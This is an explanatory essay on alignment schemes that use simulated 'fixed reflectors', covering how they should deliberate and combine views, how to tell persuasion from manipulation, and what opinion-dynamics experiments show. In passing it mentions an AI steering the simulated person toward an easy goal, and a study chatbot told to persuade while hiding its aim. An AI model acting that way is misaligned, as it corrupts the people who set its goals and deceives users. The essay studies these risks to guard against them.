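# How several idealized reflectors should deliberate and decide together

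## What fixed reflectors are and why they need rules for deciding together

A fixed reflector is a person, or a faithful model of one, as they were at a chosen moment, who serves as the starting point for a very long process of reflection. The idea comes from work on what a powerful artificial intelligence should aim at. Nobody can list everything people value, and much of what people ask for today rests on ignorance or confusion. A designer can instead choose a procedure that gives certain people ample time and information, shields them from outside pressure and from any AI that could steer them, and has the powerful AI act on what they conclude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of strategy indirect normativity, because the designer specifies how to find the goal rather than the goal itself.

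The designer fixes who the reflectors are but lets their values change. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on an AI alignment wiki, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. An AI that took this instruction as final would still be carrying it out, but one that deferred to a few Greeks who went on to think for ten thousand years might be doing something else by now.

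In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) described a precise goal for an AI. He knew of no earlier precise goal of this type that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. The scheme starts from a snapshot of one person's brain. In a simulation with unlimited computing power, that person thinks, builds whatever help they need, and eventually outputs a number, which the AI treats as the measure of its success. In principle, the AI can reason about what the simulation would output without running it.

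In the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a LessWrong post on the same scheme, one reader worried that the AI might influence the simulated person into choosing a goal that is easy to satisfy. Another answered that the simulation should take no input from the AI, at least until the people inside know enough to accept it safely. The proposal therefore has two parts. The designer takes the people as they were before the AI could influence them, and then protects their reflection so that it cannot influence them later.

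The best-known relative of these schemes is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Just as a helpful friend would work out what Fred wants, an AI running CEV would work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of people can outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. Yudkowsky also asked what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", because other people help us become kinder and he did not want to model who each person would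 become by making every decision alone.

Under CEV, the AI both predicts where reflection would lead and combines the results. Fixed reflectors do much of the reflecting and combining themselves. A variant of CEV by Nick Tarleton is closer to this approach. It extrapolates each individual separately and then has the extrapolated people negotiate one set of goals for the AI.

Recent writers on alignment are wary of CEV. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV makes correctness depend on what humanity would want, and so requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. Fixed reflectors weaken this objection but don't remove it, since a designer still needs faithful models and has to know which conditions are good for thinking. *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. This is the more serious concern for a group of reflectors,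 because if they have no common endpoint, much of the outcome depends on the rule that combines their views.

### Why one reflector is not enough

Christiano's scheme starts with a single person, and readers of the post raised several objections to that. One was that someone locked away for decades with a moral question might grow resentful and answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would probably begin by making a very pleasant place to work and a community to work with, perhaps out of copies of themselves. Readers also objected that the process could be chaotic, with the first decisions about the environment shaping all the later ones, and that a person with total control of their surroundings would have every incentive to enjoy themselves and put the question off forever. Another reader thought that organizing a society of simulated people,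 while also keeping one's own values from drifting, was "far too hard for one person".

Nobody has been able to test these objections by running the simulation. But the worry about early choices is hard to dismiss, and Yudkowsky had raised it himself. In his example, Fred comes from a society that has never heard of AI, and he would need years of education before he could say what an AI should do. Different continuations of the same Fred would probably give different answers. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread". A single reflector gives one answer and doesn't show how wide the spread is.

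Running many copies of the same person is an obvious remedy, but it brings a difficulty that philosophers had already encountered. Ideal advisor theories hold that something is good for a person if a fully informed, fully rational version of that person would advise them to pursue it. David Sobel raised four objections to such theories in 1994. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) asked whether those objections also apply to extrapolating one person's wishes.

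Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that the ideal advisor's outlook changes over time, so a person has many advisors who may contradict each other. Picking the advisor of one particular day looks arbitrary. Two more objections concern experience. Suppose a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life spoils their judgment of another. The advisor would then have to live each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that someone with all those memories could judge each life fairly, and he thought the process might drive the advisor insane. His remaining objection is that an advisor used to such an elevated state might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

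Muehlhauser and Williamson's answer, which borrows from Bostrom, is to simulate many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and to seat some of them in a parliament where they vote and trade. Having several voices is then not a problem, because the parliament exists to combine them. The amnesia objections no longer apply either, because no member has to live more than one life. They concede that the "better off dead" objection may still apply. They also list other worries: no member will have all the experience needed to compare every life, random selection could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the possible lives lead to insanity, and the designer may have obligations to the simulations if they are accurate.

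Their defence works partly because they ask less of the parliament than Sobel asked of an ideal advisor. An ideal advisor theory has to define what a person's good is in every case, while the parliament only has to help an AI find out with reasonable accuracy, and a flawed method can still be useful for that. But the reply to "too many voices" is weaker than it looks. It doesn't specify which voting rule the copies will use or what they may trade, and different rules can produce different verdicts from the same copies.

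Copying one person also doesn't correct that person's partiality. If the original person cares mostly about their own country or religion, many of the copies may well do the same. Yudkowsky thought that an AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and according to Arbital, people who extrapolate only themselves and their friends are "being jerks to everyone else". So there is a case for starting from different people, although they will disagree more than copies would.

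### Why disagreement may survive ideal reflection

There is some reason to hope that long reflection would lead everyone to the same moral views. Much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people can disagree about legal euthanasia simply because they expect different consequences from it, and full information would settle that. Other disputes come from reasoning errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out.

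Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), accept all this and still do not expect full convergence. They note that people now agree on goods such as health and wealth largely because these serve almost any goal. As people become able to pursue their final goals more exactly, this agreement weakens, and a life built for the greatest pleasure looks less and less like one built for the greatest satisfaction of preferences. They compare reflection to walking: two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction has put them far apart.

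The analogy assumes that both walkers can see the same mountain and want to reach it, so a longer walk brings them together. Whether ethics has such a mountain is disputed, and the case for convergence depends on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider convergence of belief more likely if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, though people might then know what is right and not care to do it. If there are no such facts, they argue, ethics has too many "free parameters" to expect convergence. Even two people who end up as classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give a strong intuition against a simple theory.

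This is a persuasive case that disagreement *could* last, which is reason enough for a designer to include a rule for combining the reflectors' views. The rule will matter little if they converge, but if they keep disagreeing, the AI has nothing definite to act on without one.

### Two tasks: deliberating and aggregating

A group of reflectors has to deliberate and to aggregate its members' views. During deliberation, their views may change, and the rules set who may say what to whom, in what order, and when discussion ends. During aggregation, a rule turns their final views into one result without changing those views.

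Arbital has an example for each. In the first, two scientists disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure or a compromise between the two, but they can agree on a method of finding out. In the second, two people want juice and a friend can bring only one kind. The friend should look for a juice that both would like and, if there isn't one, flip a coin. Argument is the right way to settle the first disagreement, but it soon stops helping with the second, where people can only ask for a fair way of splitting the difference. Reflectors, however, will often not know which kind of disagreement they have until they have talked for a long time.

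Deliberation can fail to end without an aggregation rule. If the group simply talks until everyone agrees, the most stubborn member gains a great deal of power, however weak their arguments. But if the group applies an aggregation rule without deliberating first, it counts members' mistakes as if they were values. Fred would vote for box A, and even a perfectly fair rule would count his vote. The group could also choose only among options that somebody had already thought of. Deliberation can correct mistakes, but it also gives a clever speaker the chance to manipulate people by changing their minds in ways that bypass their judgment, so whoever designs the aggregation rule cannot simply trust whatever the discussion produces.

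Someone has to choose the starting rules, because the reflectors cannot vote on a voting rule without already having one. Yudkowsky faced the same problem with CEV and concluded that the programmers have to supply a good enough starting procedure, which people's extrapolated wishes could then revise or replace. He also noticed that if the starting rules require compromise on everything, including changes to the rules, that requirement is almost impossible to remove. Settling the starting rules early helps because, as Arbital's page points out, people find it easier to agree on a method before it has produced an answer.

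### Measuring preferences, and a case with 20 reflectors

Comparing rules exactly requires a measure of how strongly people prefer things, and the standard measure is utility. A person's best option has utility 1 and their worst has utility 0. An option in between has utility 0.7 if the person would be indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best option and a 30% chance of the worst. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection, and this is the kind of utility that matters at the aggregation stage.

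A gamble of this kind is called a lottery, which is a list of options with probabilities that add up to 1. A lottery's value to a person, its expected utility, is the sum of each option's probability times its utility to that person. Some aggregation rules are designed to produce a lottery so that a minority gets a chance in proportion to its size.

Preferences alone don't let us compare utilities across people. Multiplying all of one reflector's utilities by ten would not change how it ranks any options or lotteries, so its preferences don't determine which scale is right. A rule that adds up utilities therefore needs an extra assumption about scale. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that the same problem arises even between versions of one person at different times.

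The idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off by its own standards and none worse off, needs no such assumption. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob promises to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the deal makes the world better.

The later sections use the same worked example, with invented numbers, of 20 reflectors in three blocs. Members of a bloc have the same utilities, which are the ones they would hold if they understood all four options.

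| Bloc | Members | Option a | Option b | Option c | Option m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Y | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Z | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |

No bloc has the 11 members needed for a majority. At first the reflectors know only of options a, b and c. Option m is a compromise that nobody thinks of until discussion begins.

Suppose that, before any discussion, the group were about to toss a fair coin to choose between a and b. X and Y would each have an expected utility of 0.5, and Z would have 0.2 (the average of 0 and 0.4). Replacing the coin toss with m would give them 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, which is a Pareto improvement. Replacing a with m would not be a Pareto improvement, because X's utility would fall from 1 to 0.7.

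## How to tell persuasion from manipulation and domination

The 20 reflectors find option m only because they talk. Somebody has to think of it, explain it, and convince X and Y to stop holding out for their favourites. But a speaker with the same skills might talk two members of Z into supporting option a, which is worth nothing to them, giving X the 11 votes it needs. A designer wants rules that make it easy to discover m and hard to trick Z, so the designer has to tell these two kinds of conversation apart.

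### Why talking is part of the problem

Paul Christiano separates deliberation from competition. People deliberate when they think about what they want, learn about the world, resolve disagreements and look for better ways to do these things. They compete when they make money, run political campaigns, buy advertisements or fight wars. Competition pushes people toward whatever wins, and Christiano would like it not to affect their eventual conclusions. Fixed reflectors seem to achieve most of this because nobody in a protected setting has to earn a living or win a war.

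Persuasion is partly deliberation and partly competition. Christiano thinks that talking is a critical part of deliberation. Other people have experiences and knowledge that we lack, they help to keep us sane, and hearing a view from someone who takes it seriously helps us judge it. But when Alice and Bob talk, each also has a motive to filter what the other hears, make misleading statements, and play on the other's fears and biases. If the cleverer party can manipulate the slower one, both also have a motive to race, even if they would rather take their time, and they may hand their thinking over to an AI that doesn't share their goals. Larger groups offer more ways to manipulate people, such as exploiting the group's norms or capturing more people's attention. Reflectors also have more to gain from manipulation than most people, because a powerful AI will act on whatever they decide.

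Keeping the parties apart for a time would remove the opportunity for manipulation. Christiano lists this as an option, but Alice and Bob would stop learning from each other, and either might turn hostile before they met again. They could instead promise not to race or manipulate each other, preferably before anyone has grounds for suspicion.

Such a promise helps only if people can tell when someone has broken it. Wei Dai, who has long written about these problems on LessWrong, asked Christiano how Alice could know whether Bob, or an AI acting for him, was deliberating in good faith. Dai thought that if persuasion became powerful enough, small high-trust communities could still deliberate, but mistrust would stop them from sharing their insights with outsiders. Christiano agreed that the line between deliberation and competition isn't crisp for groups, and he had no clean answer. *Risks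 from AI persuasion*, an essay based largely on Carl Shulman's ideas, describes a similar future in which people who fear manipulation let in only what already matches their ideology, and end up in isolated groups that can barely cooperate.

Dai's worry is harder to answer because it affects honest speakers too. A listener who can't tell good faith from bad may sensibly ignore both, and so never consider m. The group needs a way to recognize manipulation without having to trust the speaker.

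### One misleading speech and several definitions

Suppose the members of Z care most about wild places. Option a protects a thousand wild places for a century and then lets people clear every one. Ines, a member of X, wants two votes from Z. She describes the protected places to Z's members, beginning with the ones they love most, but doesn't mention what happens after the first century. Everything she tells them is true. Two members of Z switch to a, which wins by 11 votes to 9.

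*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, whereas rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people who change their minds through rational persuasion authentically endorse their new beliefs. Ines appears to have manipulated Z's members under both descriptions, but neither is precise enough to prove it, because the members did scrutinize her evidence and all of it held up.

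*The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018), gives the main definitions of manipulation and the objections to them. One group of definitions treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. This fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message makes someone want a drink without their thinking about it, but it doesn't fit Ines, whose listeners thought hard and reasoned sensibly from what she gave them. A looser version would count every non-rational influence as manipulation, but that would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

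Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation instead as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This is much closer to what Ines does. Z's members know that she is talking to them, and may well know that she wants a, but they can't see how she picked her facts. Open tactics are the trouble for this definition. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and neither do friends who press someone to smoke, yet most people would call both manipulative. (A reflector with centuries to spare could do a great deal of nagging.)

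Joel Rudinow's definition covers nagging, because it includes both deception and playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Ines's conduct would have to count as deception, and Robert Noggle's work helps explain how someone can deceive with true statements. In his 1996 view, there are ideals for beliefs, emotions and patterns of attention, and a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of them. Attention falls short when a person dwells on things that matter less to the choice, as Ines's long list of places makes someone do. The boundary may still be blurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation is a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give the selective use of facts as an example of persuasion where there may be no bright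 line.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gets a clearer verdict by looking at how a statement affects the listener's choice. He was writing about AI systems, whose intentions are hard to establish, so his definition leaves intentions out. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning with all the available relevant information and adequate time to think. On this definition, Ines's speech was manipulative because it moved Z's members toward a, which they would reject if they had its full description. It makes no difference that she told the truth or whether Z saw through her method.

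But a definition based only on results misses some trickery. If Ines had used the same method to win votes for an option that Z would endorse anyway, she would not count as manipulative under Tarsney's definition. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, objects to the method itself. In his example, Anna is discussing abortion with Bob and withholds some true facts about fetal development because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them. She sincerely believes her own position and may be right, but Breakey still thinks she probably wrongs Bob, who never agreed to let her decide which evidence he sees and has no reason to expect it. (If Anna were openly acting as an advocate, Bob would know to look elsewhere for the other side.) Ines doesn't even have Anna's excuse of sincerity. Breakey does allow speakers to put their strongest points first and to leave things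 out when time is short, but he says lack of time stops being an excuse in a long discussion. Reflectors have more time than anyone, so they can hardly ever use that excuse.

A standard for reflectors should cover the method of influence as well as the result. So manipulation is changing someone's mind by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. Persuasion is genuine if it works through reasons that listeners can examine and would still accept if they knew how the speaker had presented them. Z's members could examine everything Ines told them, but they would not have accepted it as support for a if they had known where she stopped and why.

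### The ideal conversation, and who dominates a real one

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas asked what a discussion would be like if only reasons counted. He distinguished strategic action, in which one person uses another's hopes and fears to get their own way, from communicative action, in which people cooperate because they freely agree that a goal is reasonable. His model of a communicative discussion became famous as the "ideal speech situation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, it has four main conditions: nobody with a relevant contribution is excluded, everyone has an equal voice, people speak their honest opinion without deception or self-deception, and nothing in the procedure coerces anyone.

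Ines's speech breaks only the condition about deception, and on a narrow reading it might not break even that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer *Jürgen Habermas* lists more concrete norms for discussion, including that speakers assert only what they genuinely believe, which Ines does. Another norm lets everyone question any assertion. But equal rights to speak don't help much when one side doesn't know what to ask, so this norm gives Z a real defence only if somebody thinks to ask what happens after the first century.

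Habermas came to think the term "ideal speech situation" was misleading, because it suggests a condition that real discussions can reach or approach. He later treated the four conditions as assumptions people have to make when they argue, but should drop if they discover exclusion or manipulation. No one can certify from observation that a real discussion meets these conditions. A designer with a complete record of a simulated discussion could judge this better than someone watching a parliament, but would still struggle to rule out self-deception.

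In *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, Estlund (2006) argues against trying to make all political discussion as much like the ideal as possible, because once people have broken one condition of an ideal, keeping to the others may make matters worse (the problem of the second best). Suppose X's nine members secretly agree to repeat each other's points. Giving each person equal speaking time now amplifies the repetition, and it might be better to give Z's four members extra time, even though that departs further from equal voice. Estlund would use the ideal to spot where a discussion has gone wrong, then look for whatever would offset the damage. He still wants formal bodies such as legislatures to keep close to the ideal rules, partly because people can argue more freely elsewhere. Protected reflectors have nowhere else to argue unless the designer provides it, which weakens the case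 for holding them to strict rules all the time.

X's repetition is an example of domination, in which one reflector or bloc has far more influence than its arguments or its agreed weight justify. The sign of domination is influence that depends on something irrelevant, such as who spoke first. A reflector can dominate without misleading anybody. Great influence alone does not show domination, since a reflector who convinces 19 others with a sound proof has done nothing wrong.

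Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measured influence of this sort among language models. One stronger model and two copies of a weaker one debated for four rounds, speaking in turn, and the majority of their final answers decided the outcome. The researchers ran ten such pairings on 798 multiple-choice questions and recorded what each model answered alone. When the two sides disagreed at the outset and the group settled on one side's answer, that side counted as having prevailed. The stronger model prevailed substantially less often when it spoke last than when it spoke first, and the group got fewer questions right. The models and questions were the same in both cases, so the stronger model's better reasoning can't explain the difference. Reflectors modelled on people might behave differently, though the paper cites research that found a similar pattern in human teams.

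These definitions give a standard for judging any rule of discussion or decision. A rule does badly if it lets a speaker like Ines succeed, or lets a bloc gain by its place in the queue what its arguments couldn't win. It also does badly if it makes everyone so guarded that nobody could ever have convinced the group of m. (Lying to a voting rule about one's preferences is a separate offence, since it changes the result without changing anyone's mind.)

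### Checks a designer could run

A designer can do things with simulated reflectors that nobody can do with ordinary people, such as copying a listener or running the same conversation twice. This makes several checks possible, some of which researchers have already tried in simpler settings.

**The designer discloses the speaker's aims** and methods to the listener, then checks whether the listener's change of mind lasts. This applies Breakey's "sunlight test", which rational manipulation fails because it can't work if the other person understands and consents to it.

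In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the effect of disclosure on 1,500 adults in the UK. Each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. People who saw no disclosure moved 12.6 points toward the policy on a 100-point scale. Those who saw a label saying they were talking to an AI moved 13.1 points, so the label made practically no difference, probably because almost everyone already knew. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, and moved only 6.3 points.

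People who read the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but some of them may have discounted good evidence because they disliked the campaign behind it, so we can't assume that manipulation accounts for the missing half. Listeners could discount an honest advocate for m in the same way. A change of mind that survives disclosure may still be unsound, since, as Tarsney points out, manipulation can work on people who know about it, as advertising does. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that a disclosure may itself mislead, and that its effect may weaken as people get used to it, which is a serious limitation if the reflectors are going to talk for centuries. The experiment does support telling listeners something they don't already know. Z gains much more from hearing that Ines chose to stop at the first century than from hearing that she belongs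 to X.

One check, taken from experiments, is to **replay the exchange in another order**. Xu and colleagues compared mirrored speaking orders, and *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a test of all six orders for three language models playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral party. In the early rounds, all three leaned further right when the Republican opened and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes tended to be the same whether an opinionated or a neutral model had opened. Longer discussion may therefore gradually remove the advantage of speaking first, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that designers shouldn't rely on this.

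A conclusion that changes with the order is suspect, but the replay doesn't show which order produced the better conclusion. Some arguments also need their order, such as a proof, which makes no sense if the conclusion comes before the steps. No order is neutral, since even a surgeon who gives a patient both the survival rate and the death rate has to begin with one of them, though this doesn't excuse choosing the order to steer the patient. The replay fails worst with Ines, because shuffling her facts might weaken the pull of her opening but wouldn't supply the fact she left out.

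**Giving the same argument in a neutral voice** is a check that follows from the definitions. If the reasons changed the listener's mind, they should do so again without the original speaker's charm, anger or persistence. Xu and colleagues provide indirect support, since they found that instructing a model to be less agreeable shifted influence toward it. But a less agreeable model may also give way less often, so the experiment doesn't isolate tone of voice. The check can also remove something the listener needs. We ask people to imagine being on the receiving end of an action partly so that they feel it, and a flat paraphrase of someone's account of their own suffering may leave out some of the evidence. Ines would pass the check, because listing her thousand places in a neutral voice would mislead people just as well.

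**Comparison with an untouched copy.** The designer keeps a copy of each listener from before the conversation and compares the copy's view with the listener's view afterwards. Xu and colleagues used the models' separate answers in much this way. On its own, this check counts learning as manipulation. For example, a member of Y who faces a coin toss between a and b might agree to replace it with m once somebody explains m to her. Her untouched copy, which has never heard of m, would keep the coin toss, so the two views differ even though nobody manipulated her.

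To find out how misleading an AI system is, Tarsney would compare people's initial views, their views after exposure to the system, and the views they endorse after seeing the relevant information and having time to think. A designer could likewise run another copy of the reflector for comparison, giving it the information and the time but never letting it meet the speaker.

| Copy of the listener | Member of Z: support a? | Member of Y: replace the coin toss with m? |
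|---|---|---|
| Untouched | No | No |
| After hearing the speaker | Yes | Yes |
| Fully informed, without the speaker | No | Yes |

Comparing Z's member with an informed copy exposes Ines, and the same comparison for Y's member clears whoever explained m. No other check reliably catches a missing fact, though a disclosure may happen to mention it. Tarsney thought that running the comparison on human subjects would take thousands of working hours per AI model, far too many to do it for every model. Simulation could greatly reduce those hours.

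Somebody still has to decide what goes into the full information and in what order. Tarsney keeps this manageable by using only publicly available information, such as anything on the internet, so that the test doesn't depend on the tester's opinions about what is rational or good. After a long reflection, however, the relevant material would include arguments that one of the reflectors invented, and whoever wrote them up for the informed copy could repeat Ines's trick. Yudkowsky's worry about spread also applies to informed copies, so a designer would need to run several and compare how often they reach each conclusion.

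An honest speaker can fail any of these checks, so a failed check is a poor reason to cancel a change of mind. Tarsney's remedy for misleading statements, which is to attach the missing context and let people judge again, suits reflectors well. The designer would tell Z's members what happens to the wild places after the first century, then ask them again whether they want a.

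## Whether the reflectors should talk, and in what order

The checks above detect manipulation after it has happened, but a designer can also reduce it by choosing whether and how the reflectors talk. The simplest option is to keep the 20 reflectors apart permanently. Otherwise, they can think alone and then meet, work in small groups whose results the designer pools, or hold one discussion for everyone. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from people estimating facts and from language models answering test questions. Neither group was deciding what a powerful AI should aim at, so the experiments are a better guide to how influence spreads than to what reflectors would conclude.

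### Keeping the reflectors apart

If the reflectors never meet, Ines can't mislead anyone. Isolation also has a statistical advantage. When people guess a quantity independently, some guess too high and others too low, so the average is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses. In *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making*, Goel and Lee (2016) retell the founding example of this "wisdom of crowds", Francis Galton's 1907 account of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the middle guess was remarkably accurate.

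The advantage of averaging depends on how much the guesses differ. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose the truth is 8 and three people guess 4, 6 and 11. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 9, which average 9.67. Their guesses average 7, and the squared distances from 7 are 9, 1 and 16, which gives a variance of 8.67. Subtracting 8.67 from 9.67 gives 1, the squared error of the average guess.

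Averaging doesn't correct errors that all 20 reflectors share, such as a false belief about how forests grow. It also can't select an option between a and b until somebody thinks of m. A member of Y might think of m alone, but she couldn't tell the other 19. The designer could collect everyone's proposals and circulate the list, though this is already a small amount of contact.

Failure would be easy to miss because nobody inside the process could notice it. A designer could check whether the final statements contradict each other on simple facts that a short conversation would have settled. The designer could also run a second isolated copy of each reflector. If two copies of the same person reach very different conclusions, isolation has preserved the effects of chance on that person's reflection as well as their values.

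### How repeated talk concentrates influence

The DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, is a simple account of what talking does to opinions. Each person's opinion is a number. In every round, each person replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions from the round before, usually including their own. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change. If p(t) is the list of opinions after round t, and T is the table of weights, then

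p(t) = T p(t − 1).

Opinions settle on a single number as long as each person's opinion can influence everyone else's, directly or through others, and the pattern of who listens to whom doesn't make the opinions cycle forever.

Suppose A, B and C are estimating what percentage of the wild places would grow back after people clear them. A gives its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and gives B's and C's opinions 0.1 each. B and C each give 0.5 to their own opinion and 0.5 to A's. A starts at 0%, and B and C start at 70%.

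| Round | A | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 70 |
| 1 | 14 | 35 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| Long run | 20 | 20 |

A plain average of the starting opinions would be about 47. To see why the group ends at 20, let a, b and c be the shares that the three starting opinions have in the final consensus. A person's share comes from the people who listen to them, in proportion to those people's own shares:

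a = 0.8a + 0.5b + 0.5c

b = 0.1a + 0.5b

c = 0.1a + 0.5c

The last two equations give b = c = 0.2a. The shares add up to 1, so 1.4a = 1. A's share is therefore 5/7, or about 71%, and B and C have 1/7 each.

A has more influence because A listens less and B and C keep treating A's opinion as new information, not because A has lied or given better reasons. In the second round, A's opinion partly reflects what B and C thought earlier, but they count it again. If the three people's starting errors are independent and equally large on average, the consensus is about as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent guesses, instead of three.

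Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when people who update this way find the truth. They assume that everyone starts with the true value plus an independent error that averages zero. As the group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks toward zero. Take a group in which one central person listens to everyone, everyone else listens only to that person, and they all weigh themselves and those they hear equally. With 20 members, the central person has about 34% of the influence. Adding members never brings this below a third, so the consensus does not approach the truth however large the group grows. A small clique can have the same effect if everybody gives it some weight, even indirectly.

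Golub and Jackson's condition is about very large groups, and no rule can eliminate the errors of 20 people. But it does give a designer a target, which is to keep the largest individual share of influence close to 1/20. Golub and Jackson also point out that how fast a group agrees is unrelated to how accurate it is. In the example, the gap between A and the others shrinks by 70% every round, so the discussion might seem to be going very well.

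The model leaves out reasons. B gives A's opinion the same weight whether A offers a proof or a hunch, so persuasion and domination are indistinguishable in the model. Real listeners may give more weight to stronger reasons, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

### One discussion for everyone

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich in isolated cubicles, in sessions of 12. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders were officially registered for 2006, five times each. Between answers, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for two others, and nothing for the remaining two. The researchers paid them for accuracy, so nobody gained by agreeing with the others.

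Seeing other people's answers drew the students' estimates together but didn't significantly improve the group's collective estimate. By the formula for squared errors, the typical student must have moved closer to the truth. But the true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so anyone relying on that range became more likely to miss it. The students also grew more confident. Reflectors who have come to agree therefore shouldn't treat their growing confidence as a sign that they are right.

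The students exchanged numbers without giving reasons. Other studies are more encouraging. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), which reviews earlier work, describes the Zurich result as surprising because Rowe, Wright and McColl had found in 2005 that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments made estimates more accurate.

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether the pattern of contact matters. They recruited groups of 40 online and asked them to estimate things such as the calories in a meal or the number of candies in a jar. Everyone answered three times. In 13 decentralized groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. In 13 centralized groups, one person saw the average of everyone else's answers, and the others saw only that person's answer. Members of eight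 control groups revised their answers alone. The table gives the error of each group's average, measured in standard deviations of people's first answers.

| Group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralized | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralized, central person on the side of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralized, central person on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

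The decentralized groups improved in 12 of 13 trials, partly because people further from the truth tended to revise more, even when their neighbours disagreed with them by the same amount. This gave accurate people more influence. The tendency is a modest sign of good judgment that the DeGroot model lacks. In the centralized groups, the result depended almost entirely on the central person's guess. Choosing a good central person would have been difficult, because people's errors on one question were almost unrelated to their errors on another, with average correlations of 0.03 to 0.04.

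*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of who talks to whom also depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. A designer can't know in advance how reflectors' first opinions will be distributed around the right answer, if there is one, so having a central figure is risky, and the stakes are very high.

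Open discussion still has a large advantage for the 20 reflectors. When one of them thinks of m, all the others hear of it immediately, and any of them can ask Ines what happens after the first century. But a mistake or a trick reaches everyone just as quickly. One sign that the discussion has failed would be that the reflectors converge and grow more confident while fully informed copies of them, who never heard the discussion, still disagree. Another would be that replays of the discussion each end in confident agreement, but on different options.

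### Small groups whose results are pooled

Dividing people into separate groups lets them argue without exposing everyone to the same influence. Navajas, Niella and colleagues tried this with an audience of 5,180 in Buenos Aires (*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, 2017). People first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, and afterwards everyone answered all eight again alone.

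The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of four group answers, from 20 people, was much more accurate than the average of the same 20 people's first answers. It also had 49% less error than the average first answer of all 1,400 people. On the questions that nobody discussed, second answers reduced the error by less than 3%, so having a second try doesn't explain the improvement. In a later experiment with 100 students, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement, and gave much lower ratings to following whoever was least willing to change their mind.

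Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, and pooling benefits from those differences. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions where a group can easily judge whether an answer is right and nobody votes strategically. Reflectors choosing among a, b and c don't meet either condition.

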